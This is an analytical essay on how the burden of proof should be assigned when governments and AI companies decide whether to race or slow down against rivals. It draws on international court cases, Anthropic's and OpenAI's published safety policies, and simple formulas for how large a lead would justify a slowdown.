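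The argument is much stronger for people in other countries. A person in Brazil or Indonesia bears the full risk of a catastrophe, has no say in what Washington or Beijing does, and may not care very much which of them wins, so neither government can plausibly claim to have that person's permission to race.

### If those who would slow down must prove it is safe

Supporters of racing can put the burden on the other side with an argument about mistakes that nobody can correct.

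1. A rival that reaches the feared capability first might keep its advantage permanently.
2. A leader that slows down cannot recover the lead it gives up.
3. A leader that races can always slow down later.
4. If one choice can be corrected and the other cannot, whoever proposes the one that cannot must show that it is safe.

The third premise is false if racing causes the catastrophe first, so irreversibility alone does not tell us who should bear the burden.

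The second premise also depends on how much a measure shortens the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws then under discussion (before 2026), and the demands likely to follow them, would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If America could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times larger under those laws. The post equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years, so by that conversion a 2% increase in training cost would shorten the lead by three to six days.

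Safety measures have since come to require more computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that overhead applied to everything that goes into training, it would cause a delay of one to two months by the same conversion. That is a sixth to a third of a six-month lead, but still far from stopping. It would be unreasonable to demand as much proof for a measure that causes a week's delay as for one that causes a year's.

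People who place the burden of proof here should also apply it to other ways of losing the lead. Astral Codex Ten points out that chip sales to China then under consideration would have cut America's computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, strongly opposed safety regulation but also worked to loosen export controls. There may be other reasons to sell chips, but an official who requires proof before giving up 2% of the advantage and not before giving up four-fifths of it isn't really worried about irreversible losses.

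### If the rival must prove that it has stopped

Both sides in Washington might prefer to make Beijing do the work, and Beijing could reason about Washington in the same way.

1. The rival knows whether its program continues, and outsiders do not.
2. It could supply the evidence much more cheaply than outsiders could find it.
3. Whoever could supply the evidence most cheaply should lose if nobody supplies it.

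The first two premises are mostly true, although a government may not know everything its companies are doing. Acting on the third would harm the wrong people. If China stays silent and America races as a result, the added risk falls on everyone, including billions of people who had no control over the evidence. A restrained rival may also have good reasons to keep inspectors out, or be unable to prove a negative, as Iraq was. And if both governments adopt this rule, each will treat the other's silence as permission to race.

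The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, adopted a milder rule in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, where Britain had no way to investigate. The judges did not shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because it controlled the area, but they allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence. Applied to AI, this rule would let Washington draw conclusions from chip counts and late releases without a confession, but not treat a rival's silence as proof.

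### Weighing costs instead

A government could also decide without assigning a burden of proof. The threshold formula compares the expected losses from racing and from slowing down, and it gives an answer for every probability that the threat is live, so neither side has to win by default. On this view, a burden of proof is a crude substitute for the calculation, suited to judges who have to name a winner and cannot consider the harm each verdict would do to the world.

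This is a good way to set the standard, but the formula needs figures that nobody has measured, and when people disagree about them, someone must still decide who has to prove what. Suppose a rival victory would be half as bad as the catastrophe, racing lowers the chance of that victory by 0.4, and experts' estimates of the catastrophe risk that racing adds range from 0.02 to 0.1. The threshold then lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the probability of a live threat is 0.3, the government should race if it accepts the lowest risk estimate and slow down if it accepts the highest. It will use 0.02 if critics must prove that racing is dangerous, and 0.1 if developers must prove that racing is fairly safe.

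The developers are the better choice to bear the burden of proof. They hold most of the relevant evidence, such as test results and incident records, and they profit from a low estimate. The argument that whoever holds the evidence should supply it is much stronger for developers than for a foreign government, because the developers' own government can order them to hand it over and punish them if they refuse.

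### What a court demanded of a state claiming self-defence

In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice (2003) examined two American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy attacked platforms that it said were helping Iran attack ships. In April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and the navy attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence.

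The judges required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired it, but the judges saw no need to decide between the two countries, because the American claim failed if the evidence did not show that Iran was responsible.

They found that it did not. The satellite images of the supposed launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified, ten years after the event, that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but he had seen neither the launch nor the impact. Shipping and military publications had blamed Iran, but the judges could not tell where they had got their information, and recalled an earlier warning that many reports of the same fact may come from a single source. That warning also applies to the many estimates of chip smuggling that rely on a few press investigations.

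The evidence about the mine was stronger. Searchers had found other mines in the area whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including mines found aboard an Iranian ship. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", so the United States again failed to prove its claim.

The United States also asked for "a measure of discretion" in deciding what its security required. The judges replied that the test of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". They noted that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but found no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. A government that says it has no choice but to race would face a similar objection if it had never asked its rival to slow down.

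The judges rejected the American defence, but they also rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had violated a treaty protecting trade between the two countries, so the United States paid no compensation.

The judges did not say how probable Iran's responsibility had to be, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the judgment for this. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a state could meet it without a confession or a captured order.

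The comparison with racing fails in several ways. International law forbids the use of force with few exceptions, so a state that claims an exception has to prove that it applies. No treaty forbids a country from developing AI quickly. The case for putting the burden of proof on the racing country therefore has to rest on the moral claim that people may not impose grave risks on others without good reason, and neither government has signed an agreement accepting that claim.

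The judges were also asking about something that had already happened, whether Iran had fired the missile. The rival premise is a forecast of what a rival would do if the leader slowed down, and evidence for a forecast is hardly ever conclusive. A government that had to meet the standard the judges applied to the mine could almost never race, even against a real threat. The judges ruled sixteen years after the first attack, when a mistake would no longer put anyone in danger, while a government deciding about AI has only months to decide.

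The burden on the racing side is heavier because the American navy used force against the country it accused, while racing also endangers the racing side's own citizens and every neutral country. The case therefore supports asking the racing side to prove its claim, but it is a poor guide to how much proof to require.

### What two companies have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about what they will do when competitors are close or careless, and Anthropic's are more detailed. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company used to promise that it would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with ones that depend partly on other developers. It reasoned that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the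 pace.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay AI development and deployment as needed if it is ahead of its competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, but Anthropic may end it sooner if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

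Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the evidence about competitors is clear, so the burden of proof is on those arguing for delay. Anthropic could end a delay if it became unsure of its lead, even without any sign that a competitor had caught up. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant".

The word "competitor" also covers far more rivals than the lesser-evil justification does. Suppose every Chinese laboratory closed, but OpenAI was about to build a similar model. The authoritarian rival that Anthropic's chief executive cites as a reason not to pause would be gone, but this promise still would not require Anthropic to delay. If all such competitors had strong safety measures, a separate promise would require Anthropic to match them.

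OpenAI's rule concerns weaker safeguards rather than delays. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to take the extra risk. The trigger is a release that outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic has to forecast what competitors will build.

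| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must establish | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| What it does then | Delays until it can argue that the risk is contained | May lower its own requirements |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | It has no duty to delay | The requirements stay in place |
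| Who decides | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Its management, after advice from an internal safety group |
| When the judgment ends | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead | No expiry date among the conditions |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether a competitor is close enough to matter work for a company that gains from moving faster. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but management makes the final decision. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, to explicitly approve the risk report behind a decision to continue if the risks already posed by other developers play a major role in that decision. If Anthropic also judges that AI systems like its own impose a high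 risk across the industry, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. He is right about the text. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, notes that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the old promise was less firm than it looked. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in circumstances its policy does not cover. That does not commit it to pausing, but the delay it announced in November suggests that it is willing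 to.

OpenAI's promises may be even weaker. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not guarantee that OpenAI will reduce risks at all. If they are right, whether the framework's requirements bind OpenAI matters more than when OpenAI may lower them. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause on competitors may change.

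### How large a lead is enough

A party can meet a burden of proof only if the standard stays fixed, and Qian argues that in Washington it does not. On a recent trip there, several people told her that the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation to get further ahead, which would make it more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that they wanted the largest lead possible.

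Qian writes that when tests show China behind, people turn to its engineers, electricity or data and suggest that one of these will soon let it catch up. She replies that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips it lacks. Its companies train largely on the same internet as American ones, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. She concludes that these three advantages would not matter much during a slowdown.

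Her question is a good test for any new objection. A large supply of young engineers may help China in 2035 without affecting who leads in 2027. If people can keep raising such advantages, those who want to slow down can never finish proving their case. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Her evidence about Washington comes from her own conversations, and some people have said how large a lead they want. In its May paper, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months. But that was a goal for export controls, not a promise to slow down after reaching it.

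Officials could reply that any fixed number would be unsafe because AI progress may speed up suddenly. If AI systems take over most of the research, a rival might make a year's worth of today's progress in three months and erase a lead that had looked comfortable. This is a serious objection, but faster progress also leaves less time to notice that a system is dangerous, which makes racing riskier.

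A government can deal with this uncertainty by committing to a rule instead of a number. The lead it needs is

*d* + *v*(*n* + *m*),

where *d* is the number of months of lead it plans to give up, *n* is how many months it would need to notice that the rival had begun to sprint, *m* is how many it would need to return to full speed, and *v* is how many months of the gap the rival could close each month. The table assumes that the government plans to give up two months and needs one month to return to full speed.

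| Gap the rival closes each month | Lead needed if noticing takes 3 months | Lead needed if noticing takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 18 months | 10 months |

If *v* is 1, ChinaTalk's estimate of a six- to seven-month American lead is just enough for this slowdown. If *v* is 4, the lead is far too short in either column. The officials who distrust fixed numbers are right that the answer could change a great deal. But under this rule it changes only when someone produces a new estimate of one of these quantities that others can check. An official who brought up Chinese electricity would have to say how much it would raise *v*.

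### Making the burden possible to meet

Governments and companies could keep the standard from shifting by publishing their criteria in advance. For example, Washington might announce that it would give up two months of its lead if private tests put China at least ten months behind at two successive releases, and a search able to catch 60% of large hidden projects found none. A restrained rival would then know what evidence to provide. Because a deceptive rival would know this too, the criteria should combine kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together. A company can look ten months behind by withholding its best model, but it can't easily also hide the chips that trained it.

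Criteria are of little use if whoever wrote them can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were minor, and Anthropic records each one in a public log. But it doesn't have to publish a new version until the day that version takes effect, so it could in principle drop a criterion on the day it would have applied. A waiting period of several months would prevent this. A law would be even harder for a company to change, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

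A judgment about a rival can also remain in force long after anyone has checked it. A government could limit this by requiring renewal, so that permission to race expired every three months unless officials showed again that the threat was live. Suppose officials have a 60% chance at each review of noticing that the threat has ended, independently of earlier reviews. If it ended just after a review, the race would continue needlessly for an average of five months. With annual reviews, the average would be twenty months. Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, could serve this purpose if the company had to show again in each one that a competitor was close.

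Renewals easily become a formality. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. To avoid this, the government could accept only evidence gathered since the last review and require officials to state what finding would have led them to stop.

Independent reviewers would make the review less likely to become a formality, if they knew enough about the rival. Anthropic's external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete version of the risk report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot block a decision. Anthropic chooses them for their expertise in testing AI systems, but an expert in testing Claude may know very little about Huawei's factories or China's hidden data centres. Intelligence analysts know more about those but may share their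 government's assumptions, as the American agencies did about Iraq. A review panel would need both kinds of expert, and at least one member whose job was to argue that the threat had ended.

A government can also slow down in steps rather than through a single decision. It might start with monitoring and tests that take days or weeks, then limit the use of AI to automate research, and only later delay the next large training run. A small step needs less proof than a large one, because a mistake would lose less of the lead. Between steps, officials could watch whether the rival slowed down as well, which would be better evidence of its intentions than anything it did while the leader was racing. The lost time would still add up, so the government would have to weigh the total against its lead.

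Steps that are easy to reverse are also less convincing to the other side. If American companies could return to full speed within a week, Chinese officials would have little reason to treat the slowdown as a commitment, and might use the time to catch up. A slowdown that took three months to reverse would persuade them more, but by the rule above it would require a longer lead. If noticing a sprint took three months and the rival closed one month of the gap each month, the lead would have to be eight months instead of six.
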